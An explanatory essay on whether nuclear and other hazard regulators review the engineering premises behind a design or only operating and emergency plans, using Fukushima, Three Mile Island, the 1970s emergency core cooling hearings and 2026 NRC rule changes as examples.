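# Whether regulators review the engineering premises of high-risk technologies or only the plans for operating them

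## Engineering premises, operational plans and what a regulator can examine

Governments oversee hazardous technologies, such as nuclear reactors, dams, airliners and chemical plants, through agencies that can permit, restrict or stop their use. A company that wants to build or run one has to persuade the agency that it is safe enough. Much of what the company submits describes what people will do, such as how operators will start a pump, who checks a valve and how often, and where residents should go if something escapes. These documents are called operational plans, and they include operating procedures, management systems and emergency plans. The plans rely on claims about the physical world, such as the highest flood a site will face or the time a pilot needs to notice a fault and react. Such a claim is an engineering premise if the case for the technology's safety depends on it and the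 people who write the procedures take it as given.

Critics of safety agencies say that regulators examine only the operating plans for a technology, not its engineering premises. The agencies reply that checking the engineering is central to their work. The disagreement covers nuclear power, bridges, medical devices, offshore drilling and, more recently, advanced AI. It arises partly because people use the word "review" to mean different things.

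### One plant, four layers

Suppose the designers of a nuclear plant on a low coast study the tide and storm records and conclude that the sea will never rise more than 6 metres at the site. That figure is the premise. Their design based on it has a 6-metre sea wall, with the emergency generators, switchgear and drainage pumps on the dry ground behind it. The operating company then writes procedures for storm warnings, in which staff close the gates, start the first pump, check the water level every hour, and switch to the spare pump if the first one stops. Finally, the company and the local authority draft an emergency plan with sirens, buses and an evacuation route along the coast road.

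Each group works from what the previous group decided. Engineers size the pumps for rain and spray because they expect the wall to hold. Officials then time the evacuation by counting on the extra hours that working pumps and generators would provide.

Then a 14-metre wave arrives. (The numbers follow Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. A task force of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the NRC, reported that year that the tsunami there exceeded 14 metres and overtopped the site's protection by about 8.)

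The premise is wrong by 8 metres, so the wall is under water even though it is as high and as strong as the drawings require. A 5-metre wave leaves the generators dry, but a 7-metre wave may flood them as completely as a 14-metre one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls this a cliff edge effect in its 2022 safety glossary, meaning that a small change in some quantity abruptly moves a facility from one state into another. A modest error in the premise could therefore have done the plant as much damage as a large one.

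The procedures are of little use at this point, because even if the staff follow every step, the pumps need electricity and the generators are flooded. The spare pump stands in the same water as the first. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that backups protect against parts that fail at random but not against design errors. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed because its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded. This noise was normal and expected, but the software engineers had been led to believe that such a signal meant touchdown, so the software shut off the engines while the craft was still descending. The legs, the software and the engines all worked as specified, so an inspector who compared each part with its specification would have passed them all.

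Good procedures can even do harm when they are based on a mistaken understanding of the plant. Ohio University's *Normal Accidents*, a teaching summary of the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book, describes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and drained about a third of the reactor's cooling water. The control panel light showed only that the valve had received the command to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. They then cut back the emergency water supply, as standard procedure required, to keep a surge tank from filling up. Perrow advised treating a long run of "operator error" in an industry as a sign that the design may make the operators' task impossible.

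The emergency plan remains the most useful of the four layers because it assumes that everything else has failed. People who evacuate avoid the radiation. But the plan can't save the plant or the land around it, and how many people it saves depends on whether it also uses the 6-metre figure. If it does, it relies on a coast road that is under water and sirens that have no power. Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for multiple layers of protection, and the IAEA treats the layers' independence as a necessary part of it. In the invented plant, four layers rely on the same number, so they are much less independent than they look on paper.

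An inspector who came the day before could have measured the wall, timed the pumps, read the procedures, watched an evacuation drill and passed everything without testing the number six. Testing it would have taken different people and evidence: geologists looking inland for sand left by older waves, seismologists modelling the offshore faults, and someone asking how many years of tide records the designers had used.

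The designers could also have made the plant's safety depend less on the flood estimate. If they had built on a bluff 30 metres above the sea, an 8-metre error in the estimate would not have mattered. This is an inherently safer design, one that removes or reduces a hazard instead of adding equipment or procedures to contain it. Leveson and colleagues rank protective add-ons among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and removing the hazard among the best and usually the cheapest. A regulator who first reviews the project after the company has poured the concrete can no longer ask for a higher site.

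### The design basis and the licence

The 6-metre figure is part of the plant's design basis, the set of accidents and natural hazards that a facility must be built to withstand. US law has a more exact definition, which the industry's trade group reprinted in the NEI's *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000). It covers the functions that a piece of the plant has to perform and the values "chosen for controlling parameters as reference bounds for design". As the word "chosen" implies, a design basis is a decision rather than a measurement. The definition allows engineers to derive these values either from generally accepted good practice or from an analysis of what a supposed accident would do. In the invented plant, the designers might have taken 6 metres from what other plants on that coast had built to, or calculated it for their own site. A reviewer would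 have to check the figure quite differently in each case.

Anything more severe is a beyond-design-basis event. The NRC's glossary entry *Beyond design-basis accidents* defines these as accidents that are possible but were judged too unlikely for designers to consider fully. The agency adds that analysts still study them to learn what a design can withstand. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, has a category in between. Its *Glossary of terms*, written for the draft 2026 edition of its safety principles, includes "design extension conditions", which designers do consider, but with less conservative analysis than they apply to the design basis.

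Engineers also study accidents beyond the design basis. The line mostly separates what an owner must build for from what an owner might be asked to add. The NRC task force observed in 2011 that people had frequently equated the design basis with adequate protection of the public, and treated anything beyond it as an enhancement. The agency had typically required such enhancements only where they substantially improved safety and justified their cost. Regulators can also move the line. The law firm Morgan Lewis has described draft NRC guidance that would let staff treat breaks at certain places in a reactor's pipes as beyond-design-basis accidents, although staff would normally analyse them as design-basis ones. This would change the premise about which breaks to build for without any change to the pipes.

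Licensing is when the agency can refuse permission. In a draft guide, the IAEA (2025) counts licensing as a form of authorization, meaning written permission from a public body for an operator to carry out specified activities. Its glossary divides a facility's life, and the licensing that goes with it, into siting, design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. The flood height is considered during siting and design. The agency inspects pump procedures and evacuation drills repeatedly in the later stages, over decades, so even a conscientious agency can spend most of its time on plans.

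How closely an agency examines a premise also depends on the type of rule it enforces. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Coglianese and Lazer, classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in.

- A prescriptive rule (technology-based, in their vocabulary) fixes the equipment or the steps: build an 8-metre wall.
- A performance-based rule fixes the result and leaves the means open: no flood may disable the reactor's cooling.
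- Management-based regulation requires the firm to analyse its own risks and plan for them, without prescribing the design or the result.

A safety case covers both engineering premises and operational plans. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The company has to make this argument.

Under the prescriptive rule, the agency's own engineers picked the number, and a company can comply fully even if that number is wrong. Under the performance-based rule, the company must show by calculation that the cooling would survive an extreme flood, because nobody can wait for one to test it. The flood height is an input to that calculation. Under management-based regulation, the company picks the number, and schemes differ on whether an official ever reviews it. *Management-Based Regulation* gives the example of US meat plants, which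 must identify the hazards in their own processing lines and set their own limits for controlling them. They do not need inspectors' approval before they start, but inspectors can later review the plan and find it inadequate.

### What "the regulator did not review it" can mean

After a disaster, people often say that the regulator never reviewed the assumption that failed. This claim can describe at least four different sequences of events, which call for different remedies.

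The law required the coastal company to file only its evacuation plan and pump test records, so the flood study stayed at head office. Because of this gap in the law, the agency's staff, however good they may have been, had no occasion to see the figure in it and perhaps no power to demand it.

*The regulator accepted it on the developer's word.* Here the agency has the flood study on file, but a reviewer confirmed only that it existed, that a qualified engineer had signed it and that the wall matched it. This history is the hardest to detect from outside, because its paper trail (a submission, some questions, an approval) can look just like that of a real examination. The signs are the absence of any independent calculation or of any question about where the data came from.

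*The regulator examined the premise once and never again.* Suppose that in 1970 the agency's hydrologists worked through the tide records and reasonably agreed on a maximum wave height of 6 metres. In 1995 a geologist found sand from a much larger wave 3 kilometres inland, but nobody reviewed the figure again. The original review may have been good, and stricter licensing in 1970 would have changed nothing because the evidence did not yet exist.

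*The regulator examined it and misjudged it.* The agency ran its own model, with its own experts, and also got 6 metres. In that case the accusation is strictly false, because the review took place. More review of the same kind would probably have repeated the mistake, particularly if both teams had learned the same methods and used the same records. A wider safety margin, reviewers from another discipline, or the bluff might have helped.

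Real cases can combine these. An agency may accept a figure without checking it at licensing and then not revisit it for forty years, which makes two failures by different people at different times. A regulator may also examine one premise closely and never see a related one. Asking whether the regulator reviewed the design is therefore usually too coarse, and it helps to ask about each number separately.

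### The charge and the reply

The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, made a version of the charge in 2011, a few months after Fukushima. From NRC records and interviews, its reporters concluded that reactor safety often rested on assumptions and calculations that gave utilities "wide latitude". The assumptions were that no earthquake would be stronger than seismologists predicted, no flood would be higher than hydrologists estimated, and the valves would open. The reporters put much of the blame on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often a system will fail badly from the failure rates of its parts and the ways those failures combine. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, told them that such calculations could in principle be equivalent to fixed rules if dispassionate analysts did the work, but that in practice the calculations were more flexible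 and harder to criticise.

The evidence in the article is mixed. That August an earthquake had shaken a Virginia plant more than twice as hard, by the reporters' account, as its design allowed for, so at least one premise had been too low. The NRC's spokesman answered that every plant caught up in that year's floods, tornadoes, earthquake and hurricane had either kept running safely or shut down safely. Both can be true, because engineers build in a safety margin that can make up for a wrong number. But when a plant survives on its margin, we learn little about how carefully anyone checked the number. The article's clearest example of something the NRC did not inspect is a set of plans, which is nearly the reverse of the usual accusation that regulators review only plans. These were the guidelines for operators facing a damaged reactor core, which were voluntary and outside the agency's inspection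 and enforcement.

Some of the evidence that regulators do review engineering premises comes from a frequent critic of the NRC, the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists. Its *Accidents and Transients* describes the criteria by which the agency judges whether a reactor design offers adequate protection. The accidents considered include a break in the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel and the sudden seizure of the largest cooling pump. For lesser disturbances, pressure in the vessel must not exceed 110 per cent of its design value. These are requirements for the hardware, so no emergency plan can satisfy them. In 2026 the NRC allowed applicants for commercial licences to reuse test data and analysis from government demonstration reactors, but it still maintained that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review," according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes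 rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.

An assurance of that kind describes a duty and doesn't establish how deep the reviews go. Opponents of the rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubted that independent oversight would survive it. In May 2026, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell had told Congress that the agency was losing its most experienced people and replacing them with "interns and fellows".

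Both sides also sometimes overlook that a regulator can review a design without examining the premises behind it. Criteria like those for the broken pipe test a design against an accident already on the list. An agency's engineers can prove that a wall will hold back 6 metres of water, and they would be right to call that design review, even if nobody there had asked how the 6-metre figure was chosen.

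## How nuclear regulators examine a reactor design before licensing it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests a reactor design against a list of accidents that people selected. The design then goes through several layers of review, ending in a public hearing. Reviewers question some premises closely but treat others as settled throughout.

### From design criteria to a licence

The review starts with the general design criteria, an appendix to the NRC's regulations that sets out in a few pages what the hardware of a water-cooled plant must do. One criterion requires designers to allow for the worst natural events on record near the site, and to add a margin because such records are short and imprecise. Its drafters evidently had cases like the 6-metre sea wall in mind. Another requires emergency cooling that still works after any single component fails, with either the grid or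 the plant's own generators out of service. It does not require cooling when both are lost, as happened at Fukushima, but the NRC addressed that case in a separate rule in 1988.

The criteria contain few numbers, and the agency's regulatory guides supply many of the missing ones, as Lochbaum (2016) explains in *On the Same (Nuclear) Pages*. In his examples, the NRC expects a plant to bear the weight of a once-in-100-years snowfall and to withstand tornado winds of 230 miles an hour in the central United States or 160 in the west. A company can use another method if it persuades the NRC that the result is as good or better. Otherwise it designs to the agency's premise and has little reason to study tornadoes itself.

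Designs that don't use water as a coolant need their own criteria, which the applicant proposes. In November 2026 the NRC gave Long Mott Energy a permit to build four small gas-cooled reactors beside a Dow chemical plant in Seadrift, Texas. To hold in radioactive material, the design relies mainly on coatings around tiny fuel particles instead of a heavy containment building. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the reactors have no containment, and took the permit as further evidence that the NRC is broken. The dispute is about an engineering premise, namely how much radioactive material the coatings retain when the fuel overheats.

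Regulators next examine the postulated accidents. In the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC, had no accident record to learn from, so its staff imagined the worst accident that might realistically happen and asked designers to prove that it would not harm the public. They chose a complete break in the largest pipe of the cooling system, with a simultaneous power cut and failure of one important pump or generator. Over the years the list grew to more than a dozen accidents, including power surges and a sudden loss of feedwater. It rests on the premise that any accident left off is either milder than those listed or too unlikely to matter.

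The applicant then has to show by calculation that its plant would survive each of these accidents. Its engineers model how fast the water escapes, how hot the fuel gets and how much radiation leaves the building. They report the results in a safety analysis report, along with the floods, earthquakes and weather assumed for the site. NRC staff check the report against the Standard Review Plan, a manual that Lochbaum compares to an answer key. It lists, topic by topic, which regulations apply and how to judge whether an applicant has met them. Reviewers send written questions, audit the company's calculations and rerun selected accidents on the agency's own computer models. This independent calculation makes the review a real examination rather than acceptance of the developer's word. However, the staff choose which accidents to rerun, and the manual is least helpful for problems that nobody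 foresaw when it was written.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts, then reads the application. The Atomic Energy Act, as quoted on the NRC's page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, requires the committee to advise on "the hazards of proposed or existing reactor facilities" and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. The committee can't refuse a licence, but it publishes its advice.

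The last stage is the hearing. A neighbour, a state government or a campaign group can contest specific points before a licensing board if they have evidence to support their objections. For a construction permit, the law requires a hearing even when nobody objects, and in that case the commissioners question their own staff.

NuScale, a US company developing small reactors, submitted an application of about 12,000 pages for its first design at the end of 2016. It says it had spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on the information behind the application, counting both engineering work and paperwork. The NRC accepted the application for review in March 2017 and finished the technical review about 41 months later, in August 2020. In *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, the NRC lists completing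 its reviews of NuScale's designs as one of its major accomplishments.

Three years into that review, the ACRS raised a problem with the reactor's passive cooling. The cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep a shut-down reactor shut down. When the water boils, the steam leaves the boron behind, so the condensed water that flows back to the core contains too little boron and could restart the chain reaction. NuScale altered the design to mix the boron back in, and the committee recommended approval that July. The problem concerned a basic premise, that a reactor stays off once it is shut down, and the ACRS, a panel of part-time advisers, was still finding trouble with it after three years of work by full-time staff.

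### The emergency core cooling hearings

The best-documented public test of a reactor premise concerned emergency core cooling and began with a model core about nine inches long. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, enough to melt itself if the water drains away. Licensing in the 1960s therefore relied on the emergency core cooling system, which pumps in fresh water after a pipe breaks. The Atomic Energy Commission relied on it more heavily as reactors grew, because its own research had indicated that molten fuel could burn through the steel vessel and then the concrete floor. *Nuclear Regulation in the United States and a Possible Framework for an International Regulatory Approach* (Bevelacqua, 2013) recounts how the agency realized that an accident could breach the containment building, which left the cooling system as the main protection. Industry advocates called emergency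 cooling little more than a plumbing problem and pressed for research to prove that it worked.

The research did not prove that emergency cooling would work. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho drained a small, electrically heated reactor model and injected emergency water. Most of the water never reached the core because escaping steam blocked its path and swept it out through the break that had drained the original water. By the time the pressure had fallen enough for water to get in, fuel in a real reactor might have been hot enough to collapse and block the cooling channels, or to shatter when the cold water touched it.

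Nobody knew how closely a nine-inch core resembled a twelve-foot one. The AEC's staff believed later designs would correct the problems and, in the meantime, justified the requirements by engineering judgement. The agency also tried to keep the results from the public and, as Bevelacqua notes, withheld them from Congress. In late 1971 it still estimated the odds of major core damage at one in a hundred million per reactor per year.

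The Union of Concerned Scientists and several other groups used the results to contest licences one plant at a time. The AEC issued interim criteria in 1971 and, to avoid arguing the same point at every site, opened a single national hearing on them in January 1972. The hearing lasted into 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Lawyers for the objectors cross-examined the AEC's experts and the manufacturers' engineers on physical questions. They asked whether the water would get past the steam, how far the metal tubes around the fuel would swell and block the flow, at what temperature they would turn brittle, and whether anyone had checked the computer models against a realistic experiment. Some of the most damaging testimony came from scientists at government laboratories, who doubted that the interim criteria were strict enough.

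The final rule, which the AEC issued at the end of 1973, set numerical limits that still apply to most US plants. In the calculated accident:

- the fuel tubes may not exceed 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius), where the interim limit had been 2,300;
- oxidation may not consume more than 17 per cent of the tube wall at any point, because oxidised metal is brittle;
- the reaction of hot metal with steam may not produce more than 1 per cent of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.

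The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must continue for as long as the fuel needs it. The AEC prescribed pessimistic inputs for the calculation, such as 20 per cent more heat from the shut-down fuel than the standard figure of the time. Owners of existing plants paid for expensive upgrades, and the first unit at Indian Point, near New York, closed because the changes were nearly impossible to make there.

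From 1978, researchers ran deliberate pipe-break tests on a small working reactor in Idaho, and its core stayed cooler than the licensing calculations predicted. The results supported the premise that the core would stay cool enough after a pipe break, but nobody knew it was sound in 1971, when the agency was already licensing plants based on it.

This episode is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulators look only at plans. Hundreds of hours of cross-examination dealt with how steam and metal behave, and the result was a stricter limit on hardware. It is weaker evidence that regulators examine such questions on their own initiative, since outsiders forced the hearing and the agency had held back the data. The hearing was also limited in a way few people noticed at the time, because almost everyone was arguing about what would happen after a very large pipe broke.

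### What the Kemeny Commission found

In March 1979 the core at Three Mile Island overheated after a relief valve stuck open, causing a much smaller leak than the one discussed in the hearings. About half the fuel melted. President Carter appointed the 12-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It published its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), that October.

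After taking more than 150 depositions, the commissioners found that regulators and manufacturers had been preoccupied with equipment and had neglected the people who run it, which is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint. They judged the equipment good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. They blamed the whole system that built, ran and regulated the plants, not only the operators on shift. Roger Mattson, an NRC division director, told them that his colleagues had treated the operator as "a force for good". On that view an operator could only improve matters, so leaving operators out of the calculation seemed cautious.

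The commission traced much of this to the choice of which accident to study. Engineers had decided that the worst equipment failure would be the break of a huge pipe, and they studied that "extensively and diligently". They assumed that if a plant could control a large break, smaller ones needed little analysis. But large breaks, where reviewers had put most of their effort, happen too fast for people to do anything, so automatic equipment has to handle them. Small leaks are far more common, and they develop slowly enough for operators to help or to make things worse.

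In an accident before Three Mile Island, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also turned off the emergency cooling by mistake. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor systems, wrote a memorandum urging in the strongest terms that operators get clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. Bevelacqua adds that the NRC neither evaluated the Davis-Besse event thoroughly nor passed the information on to other plants. The President's Commission also thought that the regulations had become part of the problem, because they were so long and complicated that utilities and the NRC had come to equate compliance with safety.

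The commission's evidence fairly directly contradicts the critics' account of what regulators review. The NRC of the 1970s examined hardware closely and procedures poorly, and the commissioners considered the procedures for this accident confusing enough to lead operators into the wrong actions. Yet the failure they described also fits the definition of a wrong engineering premise. The safety case depended on the claims that analyzing the largest break covered all smaller ones and that operators would do no harm. The NRC had tested neither claim the way it had tested the fuel temperature.

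### Emergency plans as a condition of a licence

Emergency plans for people living near the plants had received even less attention. Before 1979 the NRC expected a utility to plan only for a small area around its plant, which at Three Mile Island had a radius of two miles, and it did not require an approved state evacuation plan for a licence. The President's Commission found that emergency planning had a low priority at both the AEC and the NRC. It cited their confidence in the reactors' built-in safeguards and a wish not to alarm the public.

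The commission recommended that no new plant receive an operating licence until the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had approved the state's emergency plan. The NRC adopted a version of this in 1980. Under the rule, it may not issue an operating licence unless it finds reasonable assurance that people can and will take adequate protective measures in a radiological emergency. FEMA assesses the state and local plans, and the NRC assesses the utility's own plan and makes the overall finding. For a large plant, the rule set a zone of about 10 miles for sheltering or evacuating people and one of about 50 miles for keeping contaminated food and water out of use. Utilities also had to hold regular exercises with local officials. Inadequate emergency planning could now keep a finished reactor from operating, as happened at Shoreham on Long Island.

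In the same years, the NRC also set stricter requirements for training and licensing operators, promoted control-room simulators, and stationed at least two resident inspectors at each site. Much of the attention to plans that critics complain about today dates from this period, when the NRC was correcting for having looked too narrowly at machinery.

The 10-mile zone was useful because it was the same for every large plant, however safe the designer claimed the reactor was, so an error in the safety analysis did not shrink the evacuation plan. The NRC's *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors and other new technologies* (2023) instead allows applicants with new designs to size the evacuation zone by calculating how far a significant dose would reach in a credible accident. If that distance is within the site fence, the NRC requires no dedicated evacuation plan for the neighbours.

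A reasonable argument for this is that a reactor with a hundredth of the fuel can't contaminate the same area. Common Dreams' *Expert Warns US Nuclear Agency's 'Reckless' New Rule Will Weaken Emergency Safety* quotes Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, accusing the NRC of accepting "on faith" that new reactors will be safer. "On faith" is too strong, because the NRC reviews the dose calculation. But the emergency plan now depends on the same calculation as the design, so an error in it would weaken both.

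### Executive Order 14300 and the October 2026 rule

In *Executive Order 14300* of May 2025, President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. He complained that the agency had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without weighing the drawbacks, and that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The order requires a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months, less than half the time NuScale's technical review took. It also directs the NRC to focus its safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks" and to set stringent thresholds for demanding design changes during construction.

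The Department of Energy and the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) can authorise demonstration reactors themselves, without an NRC licence. For designs that either department has tested and shown to function safely, Trump directed the NRC to look only at new risks from commercial use, "rather than revisiting risks that have already been addressed". Read literally, this prevents NRC reviewers from re-examining engineering premises that another agency has already accepted.

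The rule that the NRC finalised on 22 October 2026 is milder than that sentence suggests. A commercial applicant may cite a previous authorisation as evidence that its design can perform its safety functions, but it must show how the authorisation satisfies the NRC's own regulations. The final text also requires it to account for any change in the design, the hazards, the site or the "underlying safety assumptions". A flood estimate for a test site in Idaho therefore doesn't transfer to a plant on the Texas coast. The agency received 136 distinct comments on its April proposal, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, and responded by spelling out that applicants must still meet every statutory and regulatory requirement. FedScoop reports that the NRC also added a subsection to make clear that safety standards stay the same.

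Beyond Nuclear and the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), which campaigns against nuclear power, joined 11 other groups in opposing the proposal. Their *Comments* (2026) argue that it changed the safety standard for these reactors, that no executive order can release the NRC from its statutes, and that the NRC explained the amendments in only a single paragraph. Beyond Nuclear's *NRC's "Nuclear Rubberstamp Commission" Rule* adds that Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 because one agency was both promoting and regulating reactors, and that the Department of Energy took over the promotion.

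The most specific objection is about the quality of the earlier review. National Public Radio reported in January 2026 that the Department of Energy had secretly rewritten the safety and security directives under which it authorises experimental reactors. Lyman (2026), in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives by Department of Energy*, said that the department had cut hundreds of pages of detailed requirements and left much to the companies' discretion. The NRC says it takes no part in the department's decisions. It can observe selected parts of the process, but only if the prospective applicant chooses. NRC reviewers may therefore receive a figure without having seen how it was derived.

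The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that favours new reactors, supported the rule's aim of building on earlier federal work but asked the NRC to preserve and "visibly reinforce" its independence.

The core cooling dispute provides a good argument for the rule. Regulators in 1971 had a nine-inch model and a set of computer programs, and a working demonstration reactor would have given them far more information. However, nobody stages most of the accidents on the list during a demonstration, and months of smooth running at a test site provide little evidence about how a reactor would handle a broken pipe or an extreme flood.

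Much will depend on whether NRC staff recalculate the Department of Energy's numbers with their own models or only confirm that the department approved them. The rule permits staff to recalculate, but the order points towards confirming the approval. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that guidance that took effect on 23 November gives applicants a roadmap to the NRC's requirements, but following it is voluntary. The pathway is too new for its safety evaluations to show which approach staff will take.

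### The advisory committee and the hearings in late 2026

Executive Order 14300 also directs the NRC to cut the ACRS to the minimum that the law allows and to focus it on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The agency published a rule to do this on 17 November 2026. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the committee will keep at least seven members, compared with nine over the past year and a legal maximum of 15. The NRC no longer has to send it applications to renew a plant's licence. The committee will no longer review the agency's safety research every three years, and it loses the right to recommend a new regulation and get a reply within 90 days. The commissioners can still ask it for a particular study.

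The rule also excludes some subjects from the committee's reviews, including offsite emergency preparedness and physical security, because the NRC considers them unrelated or merely tangential to a plant's safety. NRC staff and FEMA will continue to review emergency plans, and the 1980 requirement for them remains. It is still odd to describe emergency planning this way, given that the NRC made it a condition of every operating licence after the Kemeny Commission criticised its neglect. The exclusion also separates two things that the 2023 rule joined, because the committee may examine the accident calculation for a novel reactor but not the evacuation zone that follows from it.

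NRC chairman Ho Nieh presents the change as a better use of scarce expertise. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes him as saying that it focuses the committee "where it matters most", and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed it. The argument has some force for new designs, because the committee would still be free to raise novel questions about reactor physics like the boron problem at NuScale.

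The NRC issued the rule narrowing the committee's role as a direct final rule, a shortcut for changes that an agency expects to be uncontroversial. It takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless "significant adverse comments" arrive by 17 December, and *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026) described it on 1 December as still open for comment. The NRC itself decides which comments count as significant. In January 2026 it withdrew one amendment from a similar rule and confirmed the rest, and in June it let another direct final rule take effect after judging that none of the comments on it were significant adverse comments. Even a full withdrawal might only delay the change, because the NRC published an identically titled proposed rule alongside this one on the same day, which Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) describes as the fallback.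 The House of Representatives has also passed a bill that would write the committee's narrower role into law, and the bill awaits action in the Senate.

A rule published on 3 November 2026 also sets time limits for contested hearings. A hearing on a brand-new reactor design must normally finish within 18 months, and the simplest cases within six. Hearings used to wait for the staff to complete their technical review, but they will now begin as soon as practicable after a board accepts an objection. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, expects them to end "at the same time or before" that review does, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). The standard for admitting an objection stays the same, and after public comments the agency dropped a plan to stop non-lawyers from representing organisations.

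Earlier hearings could save everyone a lot of time, but objectors may have to argue against a company's application before they can read the NRC engineers' assessment of it. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the agency has abolished the file of documents that its staff used to produce for each hearing, and has codified a common practice of withholding unpublished drafts and certain internal communications. The 1972 hearings concerned a national rule rather than one plant's licence, but they were effective because the objectors found out that the government's own scientists disagreed about the cooling water.

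## Why accepted nuclear premises are hard to reopen

Since regulators set the 2,200-degree limit for fuel tubes in 1973, opponents of a plant have not been able to argue at its licensing hearing that the limit is too high, because US law treats that question as settled. The law protects many other accepted premises in similar ways from challenge by outsiders and by the NRC itself.

### Settled rules and certified designs

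Under section 2.335 of the NRC's regulations, nobody may use evidence or argument to attack a Commission licensing rule in a licensing hearing, apart from a few exceptions (eCFR, *Consideration of Commission rules and regulations in adjudicatory proceedings*). The main exception is a waiver, which the commissioners can grant (FindLaw's copy of the same section). To get one, a party has to show special circumstances in which the rule would not serve its purpose, and under NRC case law those circumstances must be peculiar to the plant. A waiver is therefore possible when a premise is wrong at one site, but not when it is wrong at every site.

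When the Pilgrim plant near Plymouth, Massachusetts, was seeking a licence renewal, the state argued that the March 2011 Fukushima accident had cast doubt on the NRC's general finding that storing spent fuel in pools has little environmental impact. The NRC refused to waive the rule containing that finding, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013. The remedy for an error in a general finding is a petition to change the rule, which can take years. *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), a rule the NRC published more than eight years after Fukushima, dealt with several petitions that followed the accident.

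Certified designs have further protection. A manufacturer can ask the NRC to certify a standard reactor design, which utilities then cite in their own applications. The certification is a regulation, so section 2.335 limits challenges to it in later hearings. A separate rule allows the NRC to change a certified design only on one of seven listed grounds, including adequate protection of the public and a substantial gain in safety that justifies its cost.

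In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove one of the seven grounds, the promotion of standardisation, and to extend this kind of finality to designs it has never certified. Under the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the licence for a single reactor could settle the adequacy of its design for later plants that copy it, provided their sites fit the conditions assumed in the original. Someone living near a possible future site could ask to join the first reactor's hearing, but they would have to follow a case about a reactor in another state, perhaps years before anyone proposed one nearby. The NRC could still intervene later if it met the legal tests for changing an approved plant.

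The proposal would also extend licence renewals from 20 years to 40, and licences to manufacture reactors from a maximum of 15 years to 40, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 26 February 2027 as the NRC's planned date for issuing the final rule.

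Regulators have good reasons to treat accepted premises as final. In a 1987 policy statement, the NRC argued that standard designs let people concentrate their effort on a few approaches, and one thorough review of a design is probably worth more than ten hurried ones. A utility that has borrowed billions of dollars also needs to know that nobody will challenge the size of the cooling pumps when the plant is half built. If every rule were open to challenge at every site, a well-funded opponent could lose an argument at one plant and make it again at the next. Under the November 2026 rules described in National Law Review, many applicants who cite an approved design also get a faster hearing.

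Finality can also restrict the company building a plant. During construction of two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, the owner had to seek NRC approval for departures from the certified design that had little to do with safety. The July 2026 proposal would let owners make more of these changes without NRC approval.

### The backfit rule

The backfit rule is the main restriction on the NRC for plants that already have a permit or licence. A backfit is a change a regulator imposes on a facility or design it has already approved. The definition in eCFR's *Backfitting* covers procedures and organisation as well as hardware, so the rule protects both a plant's accepted operating plans and its accepted engineering.

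If the coastal plant with the 6-metre sea wall were in the United States, NRC staff who thought it needed an 8-metre one would normally have to make their case in a documented analysis. They would have to show that the higher wall would substantially increase the overall protection of the public, and that this increase justified the direct and indirect costs. These would include lost income while the plant was shut down, which for a large reactor can easily be a million dollars a day. The NRC may also consider the demands on its own staff and any danger from making the plant more complicated.

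The rule waives both tests in three situations:

- the plant is breaking its licence, an NRC rule or its own written commitments;
- the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public;
- the NRC is defining, or redefining, how much protection counts as adequate.

The NRC must order any change that adequate protection requires, whatever the cost. This principle comes from a lawsuit the Union of Concerned Scientists brought against a 1985 version of the rule. A federal appeals court threw that version out in 1987 because the NRC seemed to have left room to weigh costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The court accepted that the NRC could weigh costs for improvements beyond that level, and the agency rewrote the rule in 1988 to match.

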